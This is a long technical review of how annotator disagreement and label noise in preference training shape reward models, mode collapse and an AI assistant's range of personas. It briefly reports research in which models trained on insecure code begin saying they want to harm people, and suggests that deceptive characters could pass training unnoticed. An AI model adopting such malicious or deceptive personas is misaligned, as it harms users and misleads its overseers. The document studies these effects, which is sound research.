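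A reward model can even contradict a preference that every annotator shares. This can happen when scores must come from a limited formula, but not when each answer's score can take any value. Earlier researchers showed this for linear rewards, which are weighted sums of an answer's features. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) extends the result to polynomials of any fixed degree and to neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width. In the proof for polynomials, two groups of annotators agree on only one pair of answers, and the fitted reward ranks that pair in the wrong order.

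Their intuition assumes an annotator who cares a lot about accuracy and a little about friendliness, and a reward model that can give these qualities only a fixed total weight. If most comparisons involve large differences in friendliness, the best fit puts nearly all the weight on friendliness. The model will then mis-rank a pair in which one answer is slightly more accurate and slightly less friendly. Disagreement among annotators is enough to create this limit. When some prefer A and others prefer B, the loss contains both $\log(1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)})$ and $\log(1 + e^{r_A - r_B})$, so a large gap between the two rewards raises the loss whichever answer scores higher. Contradictory labels on some pairs can therefore make the model mis-rank a pair on which the labels agree.

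These are constructed worst cases, and they don't show how often large reward models make such mistakes. Hollender and Kraiczy also prove that linear rewards respect unanimous preferences under idealised conditions, including comparisons spread evenly over all the ways answers can differ. The choice of which answers to compare may therefore matter as much as the choice of annotators.

DPO also ranks answers in Borda order if the reference model gives every answer the same probability. Holliday and colleagues show that DPO still differs from the standard way of turning Borda counts into probabilities. In particular, it breaks two rules, which say that an extra voter who ranks an option first should not harm it and that one who ranks it last should not help it.

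### Mixing helpfulness and harmlessness labels

Anthropic's dataset allows a test on real labels, because annotators compared some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. When the two sets are pooled, the criterion behind each label becomes hidden context, meaning the reward model can't see it. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each set and a third on both. They used each model to score pairs of one safe and one harmful answer, taken from adversarial tests of chatbots, and separately measured how well it predicted helpfulness labels on ordinary requests.

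| Training labels | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on both sets scored close to the midpoint on safety, which would be 28%, and kept most of its accuracy on helpfulness. This can happen even if no annotator made a mistake. A harmful answer often does more of what the user asked than a refusal does, so correct labels would rank it higher on helpfulness and lower on harmlessness. Adding more labels of the same two kinds would only reproduce the compromise more precisely.

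This conflict was built into the dataset, and Anthropic had recorded which label belonged to which set. A developer could have avoided it by training two reward models and combining them deliberately. Conflict is harder to handle when annotators interpret the same instruction differently and nobody records how.

### How reward models score contested pairs

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues catalogued the causes of disagreement and examined how reward models handle pairs on which annotators disagree. They trained models based on Llama 3 8B on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using either the majority label or every annotator's label, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset.

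Ideally, a reward model would score two responses far apart when annotators agree on the better one and close together when they are divided. One of the HelpSteer2 models, trained to predict the 1-to-5 helpfulness scores directly, had an average gap of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most called the pair a tie. The gap was 1.22 on pairs with diverging preferences. When annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions, it rose to 1.34, almost as wide as when they agreed. Bradley-Terry models behaved similarly, even when trained on all the labels.

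In theory, an even split among annotators produces a score gap of zero, but only if the pair has many labels. A real reward model has to estimate a new answer's score from its resemblance to other answers. If longer answers usually won in training, a long answer will get a high score even where people disagree about whether longer is better.

A language model prompted to act as a judge behaved similarly. On MultiPref, it chose a winner for 73.8% of pairs where annotators disagreed and 73.1% of pairs where they agreed on a winner, but 42.6% of pairs where they agreed on a tie. The contrast was weaker on HelpSteer2, where the corresponding figures were 57.3%, 64.6% and 51.9%. Replacing annotators with a language model therefore doesn't remove the problem.

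Whether a reward model's decisive scores on contested pairs are a fault depends on whether the dissenting annotators made mistakes or had different preferences. Testing whether the text of the answers predicts disagreement would help distinguish the two, since purely random mistakes would be unpredictable.

### Reward models that output a distribution

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose reward models that give each answer a range of possible scores. In the simpler version, the model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the score follows a normal distribution. The probability that A's score exceeds B's gives the training loss for a label that favours A:

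$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's mean is one point higher and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that 92% of annotators will prefer A. With standard deviations of 2, it predicts 64%. One pair isn't enough to distinguish a wide spread from a small difference in means, but comparisons with other answers can be. An answer that people either love or hate wins a middling share of votes against both weak and strong opponents.

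A second version assigns a probability to each of a fixed set of possible scores. In both versions, the spread of scores represents disagreement in the data rather than a shortage of data, so collecting more labels should not remove it.

The first benefit is a way to detect hidden context. The team calculated $r^2$, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers. In the normal version it was 0.89 for helpfulness labels, 0.77 for harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the two combined. The second version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The values depend on the method, but both versions gave the lowest $r^2$ for the combined labels, although neither version was given the information that these labels mixed two criteria.

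The second gain is that a developer can be more cautious by scoring each answer at the bottom 1% of its distribution, which penalises answers that would score very badly on some criterion or with some group of annotators.

| Version | Harmful answer scored higher, using the mean | Using the bottom 1% | Accuracy on helpfulness, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 30.5% | 20.3% | 68.4% and 66.4% |
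| Fixed set of scores | 32.1% | 13.4% | 66.2% and 66.2% |

With means alone, both versions did worse than the ordinary reward model's 25.1%, so all of the improvement came from the cautious scoring. Cautious scoring suits this conflict because the contested answers are dangerous. In the grant example, the same rule would score mentioning the grant at −1 and omitting it at 0, so the assistant would leave it out no matter how much it was worth to the students who needed it.

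Zhang and colleagues changed the training to use the full range of labels, including ties and the difference between slight and significant preferences. They also accounted for the tendency of people who like one of two similar answers to like the other. The difference between the two answers' scores then has variance $s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2\rho s_A s_B$, where the correlation $\rho$ is higher for pairs that more annotators called a tie. A difference below 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and a larger one as a significant preference. Training matches the predicted shares of these labels to the observed ones.

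The table shows how often each model predicted annotators' choices and how well it detected pairs with strong opposing preferences. The detection figure is the chance that the model ranks a random contested pair as more contested than a random agreed pair, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
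| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Normal distribution, original loss | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Normal distribution, new loss | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Classifier over scores 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

In ordinary reward models, a narrow gap between two responses' rewards did not indicate that annotators disagreed. The new loss improved detection of disagreement without reducing accuracy. The original loss greatly reduced accuracy on these datasets, though it had not done so on Anthropic's.

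These results count against the simplest form of the noise view. If annotators made mistakes at random, regardless of what the answers contained, no model could score above 0.5. The results don't distinguish between the other explanations, because people may also make more mistakes on difficult pairs or have less stable preferences about unfamiliar topics, and a model could learn to recognise both. Detection is also unreliable, since even the best model gets the order wrong about a third of the time.

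### Different scores for nearly identical inputs

Reward models can also be inconsistent in ways no annotator intended. *reWordBench* (2025) tested leading reward models on inputs reworded without changing their meaning or the correct ranking, and found that accuracy fell substantially, sometimes to well below chance. Training the models to give paraphrases similar scores made them more robust, including to other kinds of change.

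Reward models can also make the opposite error and miss a small change that matters. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, paired similar prompts that need different answers, such as what RAM and ROM stand for in computing. Reward models based on LLaMA 7B scored the right answer above the other prompt's answer 53.6% of the time. They scored an answer higher with its own prompt than with the other prompt 49.4% of the time. Three of the researchers, voting by majority on 100 examples, scored about 82% on both tests. The models date from 2023, so current ones may well do better.

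Neither study varied how much the annotators disagreed, so neither shows that contradictory labels caused all this. The closest evidence is Wu's experiment with flipped labels, in which scores depended more on length as the flip rate rose. A reward model trained on such labels would presumably score a short and a long version of the same answer further apart.

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) studied a 435-million-parameter reward model already trained on Anthropic's 160,800 pairs. It gave the rejected answer the higher score in 26% of them. This isn't necessarily a failure, since a model that fits a 70–30 split perfectly still contradicts 30% of the labels. The team also used GPT-4 Turbo to rate each answer's helpfulness and harmlessness, and its ratings showed no difference between the two answers in 73% of pairs. Where the ratings did differ, they tended to match the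 reward model's ranking. They agreed with the annotators on 86% of the pairs that the reward model had ranked the annotators' way both before and after training on this dataset, but on only 34% of those it had ranked the other way both times.

Revel and colleagues then had another language model reword 1% of the pairs while keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the annotators fell from 74% to 71%. The researchers suggest that a small change in wording is enough to reverse the order of two answers with almost the same score. Contradictory labels produce narrow gaps between scores, so they could make a reward model more sensitive to wording even if they aren't the original cause of that sensitivity.

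### Where the contradictions end up

A trained reward model ordinarily gives the same text the same score every time, so the language model never receives a reward from one annotator and a penalty from another for the same answer. It receives a compromise based on how often similar answers were preferred, with no record of who preferred them, how strongly, or whether they would choose the same way again. Any remaining inconsistency is in how the model scores different texts. Two versions of an answer can get noticeably different scores. If annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the scores must either reverse at least one of those preferences or be equal for all three answers.

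## What training does with a divided reward

A reward model turns a 60–40 split among annotators into a small difference between two scores. Reinforcement learning then magnifies that difference, because the policy gets more reward by giving the higher-scoring answer nearly every time than by giving each answer as often as annotators chose it.

### From votes to answers

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) calculate the size of this effect in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. Suppose a share $p$ of annotators prefer A to B, and the reward model has learned that share exactly.

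1. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, $p = e^{r_A}/(e^{r_A} + e^{r_B})$, so $e^{r_A}$ and $e^{r_B}$ are in the ratio $p$ to $1-p$.
2. Training maximises the reward minus the KL penalty. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one answer to the other gains nothing, so $r(y) - \beta \ln[\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)]$ has the same value for both answers.
3. Rearranging gives $\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$, where the symbol $\propto$ means "proportional to".
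4. Substituting the ratio from the first step gives

$$\pi(A) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)\, p^{1/\beta}, \qquad \pi(B) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)\, (1-p)^{1/\beta}$$

DPO has the same optimum. According to Slocum and colleagues, developers usually set beta between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the vote shares to a power between 10 and 100. The table shows how often the best policy gives answer A if the reference model gives A and B equally often.

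| Annotators who prefer A | Beta = 1 | Beta = 0.5 | Beta = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 51% | 52.0% | 59.9% |
| 55% | 55% | 59.9% | 88.1% |
| 60% | 60% | 69.2% | 98.3% |
| 80% | 80% | 94.1% | 99.9999% |

At a beta of 1, each view's share of the answers matches its share of the votes. At 0.1, a view held by 40% of annotators appears in fewer than 2% of answers, and at 0.01, a view held by just 51% appears in 98%. Training leaves the reference model's mix of answers unchanged only when the vote is exactly tied.

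GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) make the same point about rewards in general in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. Each equal increase in the reward gap between two answers multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by the same factor. With a very small beta, such as 0.001, that factor is so large that the best policy in effect gives only one answer. They argue that a narrow policy is the correct solution to the objective, and that a better training algorithm would only reach it more reliably.

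Training can favor an answer that the majority did not choose. In the earlier example with five annotators, 60% preferred A to B, but B's fitted score was 0.31 higher. At a beta of 0.1, the trained model would give B about 96% of the time.

### Mode collapse and preference collapse

Researchers call this kind of narrowing "mode collapse" when a trained model tends to give nearly the same answer each time, although several would be acceptable. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "preference collapse" for narrowing in which a model virtually ignores minority preferences.

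Preference collapse and mode collapse can happen separately. A model that always expresses the majority's opinion shows preference collapse, even if it phrases that opinion in a hundred different ways. Mode collapse can occur even where annotators have no preference, for example when a model always gives the doctor in its stories the same name.

Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. Their formula extends to several answers if one set of scores fits everyone's choices. In that case, $p$ is the share of people who like an answer best. With a beta of 0.1 and a reference model that favors none of the answers, the trained model would recommend a higher minimum wage 99.996% of the time.

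### What random errors change

Random label errors shrink the gap between scores, so they should reduce the majority's share of the model's answers. If random errors reverse 20% of labels, a 60% majority falls to 56%. The table shows the resulting share of answers at a beta of 0.1, again starting from an even mix.

| Annotators who prefer A | Labels for A after flips | A's share of answers, clean labels | A's share of answers, flipped labels |
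|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 50.6% | 59.9% | 56.0% |
| 55% | 53% | 88.1% | 76.9% |
| 60% | 56% | 98.3% | 91.8% |
| 80% | 68% | 99.9999% | 99.95% |

In the 60% case, the minority's share rises from under 2% to about 8%, still far from 40%. It would return to 40% only if accidental errors reversed 45% of the labels. Noise therefore reduces the majority's advantage but seldom restores an even mix.

Since the formula depends only on the reward divided by beta, shrinking a reward gap has the same effect as raising beta. In the 60% case, a flip rate of 20% is equivalent to raising beta from 0.1 to about 0.17. Developers tune beta by comparing results, so a developer with noisy labels could unknowingly cancel the effect by choosing a smaller value.

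These calculations assume unlimited labels. With a limited number, chance can make one of two equally popular answers look preferred. If a population is evenly split and 100 of its members vote, the result will be 55–45 or more lopsided about 37% of the time. Training on those votes at a beta of 0.1 would then give the winning answer at least 88% of the outputs.

An experiment by Gao and colleagues suggests that training does pick up such chance patterns in the labels. If labels are completely random, the formula predicts no change, so the trained model should win half its comparisons with the untrained one. When they trained on such labels, the model won fewer than half, so the noise had changed the policy for the worse.

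### Whole texts and the reference model

In practice, the reference model rarely gives two answers the same probability. Suppose it produces A 10% of the time and B 90%. At a beta of 0.1, a 51% majority for A raises its share only to 14% after training, and A needs about 55.5% of the votes to reach a 50% share. With 60% of the votes, A's share rises to 86.5%, or to 55% if accidental errors reverse a fifth of the labels.

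The last result looks balanced only because noise moved the policy back towards the reference model. If the reference model had a narrow range of answers, noisier labels would keep the policy's range narrow too. Raheja and Pochhi list too strong a KL penalty as a cause of mode collapse, which fits the formula only if the reference model is narrow.

The imbalance between specific texts can be far larger than nine to one. Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of responses with Llama 2 7B and OPT-1.3B and calculated the probability that the reference model would produce one response rather than the other. These probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more moderate. They suspect that length is responsible, because a text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words), so longer texts are usually much less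 likely. At a beta of 0.1, an 80% majority can offset odds of about a million to one, but some pairs will be more unequal than that.

The share of answers that express an opinion is also the sum of the shares of all its wordings, which don't all get the same score. At a beta of 0.1, a gap of 0.1 between two wordings multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one over the other by 2.7 compared with the reference model, though that gap corresponds to a vote of only 52.5 to 47.5. A gap of 0.3 multiplies the odds by 20. Reward models can score paraphrases differently for no good reason, so training may also favour a few phrasings that annotators never preferred.

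### How training can depart from the formula

The formula describes the best possible policy, which training may not reach. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates this with language models in which each token depends only on the previous one. Across eight random starting models, training with a small beta pushed the share of valid outputs towards 100% and their variety towards zero. The trained models ended up further from the target distribution than other policies the same kind of model could represent.

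Training can also break ties. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study a policy that gradually increases its average reward with no KL penalty. If $p_i$ is the current probability of answer $i$, and its advantage $a_i$ is its reward minus the current average reward, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

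Suppose the policy produces answer A 45% of the time, B 35% and a worse answer, C, 20%. A and B each get a reward of 1 and C gets 0, so the average reward is 0.8 and A and B each have an advantage of 0.2. The right-hand side is 0.45 × 0.2 − 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.02. A becomes more likely relative to B, despite their equal rewards, because the policy produces A more often and so reinforces it more often. If A and B were the only answers, both advantages would be zero and the probabilities would not change.

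This is consistent with the formula, in which equal rewards preserve the reference model's ratio. The KL penalty pulls the policy back towards that ratio, but only weakly when beta is small. Sinha and colleagues found that, on a grid with four equally good regions, a standard algorithm put most of its probability on one region, even with a bonus for randomness.

The algorithm was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt and rescales their rewards. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation:

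$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

This rescaling can cancel the shrinkage that label noise causes. Suppose a group contains four copies of A and four of B. With clean labels and a 60% majority, the reward gap is 0.41, so the rewards are about 0.2 above and below the average and the standard deviation is also about 0.2. The rescaled values are +1 and −1. Flipping 20% of labels reduces the gap to 0.24 but leaves the rescaled values unchanged. In this idealised case, a 51% majority changes the policy as strongly as a 99% majority. Real groups also contain other differences in score, which would make the cancellation incomplete. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that GRPO combines preferences by a different rule from standard RLHF, so the table of output shares doesn't apply to it.

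*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses GRPO when the rewards are noisy. An automatic checker passes or fails each solution but sometimes makes mistakes. $J$ is the rate at which it passes correct solutions minus the rate at which it passes wrong ones. A checker that passes 80% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones has a $J$ of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

In their model, which at first leaves out the KL penalty, wrong solutions die out whenever $J$ is above zero, so noise slows learning but doesn't change the outcome. When $J$ is zero, the mix of solutions stays fixed, and when it is below zero, wrong solutions take over. Among the correct solutions, the one that was most common at the start displaces the rest. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python with artificially corrupted rewards, its accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when $J$ was negative,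 as predicted. The experiment did not test the prediction about which correct solution survives.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have changed the amount of label noise or annotator disagreement and then measured how varied the trained model's answers were. Gao and colleagues measured win rates. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports reward accuracy and win rates for models trained on labels flipped at random or flipped to favour shorter answers. Shen and colleagues studied only reward models and found that 30% label noise reduced overconfidence. On the UltraFeedback dataset, the average mismatch between predicted probabilities and actual results fell from 0.183 to 0.086. A less confident reward model should make the policy less extreme, but they didn't train a policy to test this.

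The experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could flip different shares of the same labels, train a policy on each version with the same beta, and sample many answers to each prompt. The formula predicts that the variety of answers will move towards the reference model's level as noise increases, whereas the analysis of GRPO predicts little change.

### Narrow on each prompt, inconsistent across prompts

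Annotators disagree more on some prompts than on others. *MallowsPO* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example that people agree on the answer to a simple sum but not on the best American city to live in. The majority can also favour different qualities on different prompts.

Suppose 60% of annotators want short answers to questions about gifts, and 60% want long answers to questions about travel. The reference model gives short answers half the time on both topics. At a beta of 0.1, the trained model would give the majority's preferred length 98.3% of the time on each topic. Half its answers would still be short overall, but anyone who repeated one question would see almost no variation in length. Someone who asked about both topics might find the model curt on gifts and long-winded on travel.

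So a policy can give a narrow range of responses to each prompt but be inconsistent across prompts. This is an inference from the formula, not an experimental result. The pattern requires majorities that really differ between the two kinds of prompt, and a reward model that can tell those kinds apart, since otherwise it would pool the votes into a tie. Random label flips would produce this pattern only by chance, where labels are scarce.

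### Soft Preference Learning

Raising beta would make the policy less extreme, but it would also keep the policy close to the reference model, including its faults. Slocum and colleagues point out that the KL penalty does two jobs at once, since

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - H(\pi)$$

The entropy $H(\pi)$ measures how spread out the policy's answers are. The cross-entropy $H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ measures how unlikely the reference model finds them. Soft Preference Learning gives each term its own weight:

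$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The best policy is then $\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, p^{1/\alpha}$. Setting $\alpha = \beta$ gives ordinary RLHF. Setting $\alpha = 1$ makes each answer's probability proportional to its votes, apart from a pull towards the reference model.

Suppose the reference model produces A 10% of the time and 60% of annotators prefer A. After ordinary RLHF, the model produces A 86.5% of the time at a beta of 0.1 and 14% at a beta of 1. Soft Preference Learning has two weights, and with alpha at 1 and beta at 0.1 the model produces A 55% of the time, much closer to the annotators' 60%.

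The ratio of alpha to beta works like temperature, the usual setting for making a model's output more random, but it applies to whole answers. Ordinary temperature flattens the probabilities for each token separately, and a few odd tokens can ruin a long answer. When Slocum and colleagues asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a family member, a model trained with DPO kept using the same doctor's name and the same family relationship. Raising its temperature to 1.4 made the stories more varied but also produced many non-words. Soft Preference Learning with a ratio of 2 increased variety by a similar amount with much less damage.

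In a broader test, they trained Mistral 7B Instruct on Anthropic's preference data and generated 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They paired each of three quality measures with each of three variety measures. Their method gave a better trade-off than DPO with ordinary temperature on all nine pairs, and on six it beat every sampling method they tried. On 60 political statements, a ratio of 2 also produced a wider spread of opinions than standard DPO.

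Variety helps when a model can make many attempts at a problem and there is a way to check the answers. The table shows how often a different Mistral 7B model, trained with an alpha-to-beta ratio of 1.1, solved grade-school math problems from the GSM8K benchmark in at least one attempt.

| Difficulty | DPO, 1 attempt | Soft Preference Learning, 1 attempt | DPO, 128 attempts | Soft Preference Learning, 128 attempts |
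|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 34.2% | 24.3% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Medium | 9.0% | 5.8% | 85.3% | 81.1% |
| Hard | 1.4% | 1.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

DPO was better on easy and medium problems and on single attempts. Variety helped only on the hard problems, where DPO kept repeating the same wrong solutions. With a slightly higher temperature, DPO reached 54.1% on those problems, which gave about half of the gain without new training. With very unlikely tokens also excluded, DPO did best on the hard GSM8K problems, and Soft Preference Learning did best on the hard problems from a more difficult benchmark.

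These tests measure variety and problem-solving, not whether the answers match the annotators' votes. Xiao and colleagues come closer to measuring that. They tested a similar method, preference matching RLHF, which replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. Their first version made OPT-1.3B produce largely meaningless text, because most possible strings of tokens are nonsense and the reward model still assigns them some reward. They then limited the bonus to texts that are plausible under the reference model. To test this version, they measured the mismatch between the policy's choices between pairs of responses and the reward model's preferences, with zero meaning a match. The mismatch fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, so most of it remained.

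Proportional answers aren't always desirable. If everyone prefers A but mistakes reverse 20% of the labels, a proportional policy gives the wrong answer one time in five, while ordinary RLHF at a beta of 0.1 almost never does. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that amplifying the majority can remove noise, and suggest that losing this effect is one reason quality fell at high values of alpha. They got the best results with settings between ordinary training and full proportionality.

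### Diverse Preference Optimization

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the DPO loss but changes the preference pairs used for training. For each prompt, the current model writes many answers and a reward model scores them. DPO would normally use the best answer as the winner and the worst as the loser. The paper's method, DivPO, instead uses the most unusual high-scoring answer as the winner and the most typical low-scoring answer as the loser. A threshold sets how far below the top score an answer can fall and still count as high-scoring. The researchers judged how unusual an answer was by its probability under the model, how common its words were, or another language model's judgment.

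In the first experiment, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was prompted to generate a fictional person's first name, city of birth and occupation in a fixed format. Before training, it generated the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. The table shows the number of different names, cities and occupations as a share of correctly formatted outputs, averaged across the three categories. In online training, the model learns from new answers it generates during training.

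| Model | Different values | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| DPO | 20.4% | 99.3% |
| Online DPO | 8.5% | 99.99% |
| Online DivPO | 54.1% | 99.8% |

This also tests what happens when answers earn equal reward. DPO's training pairs set a correctly formatted answer against an incorrectly formatted one, so no name earned more reward than another. The variety of names still fell, as Sinha and colleagues' analysis would predict. The drop from the untrained model is partly an artefact, because the untrained model produced fewer than half as many valid outputs and a smaller sample contains fewer repeats. But the two DPO models produced almost the same number of valid outputs, and the online one was much less varied.

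In the second experiment, the models listed five words that might appear in a story with a given title. With a threshold of 30%, the DivPO model used 74.6% more distinct words than the DPO model, and its average reward was 6.4% lower. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 16 lists from the DPO model contained 31 different words, while 16 lists from the DivPO model contained 58. Both sets of lists had the same average reward.

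DivPO spreads probability among answers that the reward model scores highly, whether or not anyone asked for variety. It doesn't try to match annotators' votes, so an answer that 40% of annotators prefer benefits only if its score clears the threshold. If it scores low and resembles many other low-scoring answers, DivPO may choose it as the rejected answer and make it even rarer.

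## Why mixed signals might widen the range of characters

A model's character, which researchers often call a persona, is the traits, values and manner that its answers display. If some labels reward bluntness and others reward gentleness, annotators give no clear instruction about which character the model should have. One hypothesis is that the trained model then expresses a wider range of characters than it would if annotators had agreed.

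### Three senses of range

Suppose people show a chatbot a mediocre poem and ask what it thinks. The chatbot's character could vary in three ways:

- When one prompt is repeated, the chatbot may be blunt in some conversations and gentle in others.
- Across prompts and situations, it may always be blunt about poems and always be gentle about business plans.
- On request, it may play a harsh critic convincingly, even if it is gentle by default.

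*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023) measures the first two kinds of variation by comparing the wording and meaning of answers. It samples 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. Per-input diversity is the average variety within each set of 16, and across-input diversity is the variety among 500 answers, one per prompt. Answers to different prompts would differ in subject anyway, so a researcher comparing character would have to score each answer for a trait such as bluntness first.

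One character can behave differently across situations, just as one person can be formal in meetings and joke at dinner. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, describe behaviour as a stable level, plus a response to the situation, plus noise. They point out that most of the variation in people's trait-related behaviour is within individuals.

A model's ability to play characters on request can also change independently of its default character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes a shift in the assistant's default character from damage to the model's ability to play different characters and keep them distinct.

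*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) draws similar distinctions for opinions. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each opinion as often as a chosen population does, so its answers must vary when the prompt is repeated. A steerable model adopts a perspective on request. An "Overton" pluralistic model presents all the reasonable views in its response, and could do so with a single even-handed character.

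### The persona selection model

The hypothesis rests on the persona selection model (PSM), which Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out in *The Persona Selection Model*. To predict the next words of a novel or a forum argument, a language model has to predict what the people in it would say. Pretraining therefore teaches it to imitate many real and fictional characters. A chatbot's replies are the dialogue of another character, the Assistant, and post-training refines the model's picture of what the Assistant is like.

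Marks and colleagues describe this as an update to a probability distribution. Before post-training, the Assistant could be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each training example, with a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, raises the probability of characters who would be likely to give that answer and lowers the probability of the rest. If $z$ stands for a character, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(z \mid \text{examples}) \propto P(z) \prod_i P(y_i \mid x_i, z)$$

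This would explain why models trained to write insecure code can also start saying they want to harm people. Someone who inserts security flaws that nobody asked for is more likely to be malicious, so the training examples favour malicious characters. When the prompts explicitly request insecure code, the same code is only evidence that the writer follows instructions, and the broader change doesn't occur.

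After training, the model still has a distribution over characters, which need not amount to one coherent Assistant. Chance and the text of the conversation affect which version appears. *R²A* (2026) expresses this by splitting the policy into two parts. In simplified form,

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_z q(z \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, z)$$

Here $q$ is the probability that the model adopts character $z$ for this prompt, and $P$ is the probability that this character gives answer $y$. Answers can therefore vary because the model adopts different characters or because it adopts one character who gives different answers.

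Marks and colleagues credit the basic idea to Andreas and the pseudonymous writer janus, who both discussed it in 2022, and to later work by Hubinger, Shanahan, Byrnes and nostalgebraist. They leave open how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant's character explains. In its summary, *The persona selection model*, Anthropic is confident that PSM describes an important part of current models' behaviour, but less confident that it is complete.

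### The case for a wider range

PSM's main examples involve training that consistently favors one kind of behavior, whereas preference labels often conflict. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. These readings fit different characters, such as an expert who sticks to facts, a friend who offers comfort and a coach who hands out tasks. If the labels reward all three, they provide no decisive evidence against any of them.

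The strongest form of the hypothesis is that contradictory labels rule out fewer characters than consistent ones. If every label rewards bluntness, gentle characters fit the labels poorly and lose almost all their probability. If some labels reward bluntness and others gentleness, each character fits only some of them, so more characters should survive training. Chance or a small cue in the conversation could then decide which one a user meets.

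The closest precedent for this idea is the discussion of *the void*, a 2025 essay by nostalgebraist. According to a summary in *Jan's Shortform*, the essay argues that pretraining data originally contained no examples of a helpful AI assistant, so the character was underspecified and later training constrained it only lightly. A reader of the essay adds that the training dialogues also lack coherence. Many characters, including some deceptive ones, could therefore behave acceptably throughout training.

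That argument relies mainly on a lack of evidence about the Assistant, but contradictory evidence can have a different effect.

### A worked example

As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose the Assistant could be one of three characters, all equally likely at first. The blunt character gives blunt answers 75% of the time, the variable one 50% and the gentle one 25%. All their other answers are gentle. Each training episode provides one example of a blunt or gentle answer.

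Four blunt episodes have a probability of $0.75^4$, or 0.316, under the blunt character and $0.25^4$, or 0.0039, under the gentle one, so they favour the blunt character by 81 to 1. Two blunt and two gentle episodes have the same probability under both characters, $0.75^2 \times 0.25^2 = 0.035$, so they favour neither.

The mixed episodes are more probable under the variable character, at $0.5^4 = 0.0625$, than under either the blunt or the gentle one. Each further pair of opposite episodes multiplies the ratio between these probabilities by 4/3. After twenty blunt and twenty gentle episodes, the ratio is $(4/3)^{20}$, or about 315 to 1, in favor of the variable character over each of the others.

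| Training episodes | Blunt character | Gentle character | Variable character |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 4 blunt | 82.7% | 1.0% | 16.3% |
| 2 blunt, 2 gentle | 26.5% | 26.5% | 47.1% |
| 20 blunt, 20 gentle | 0.3% | 0.3% | 99.4% |

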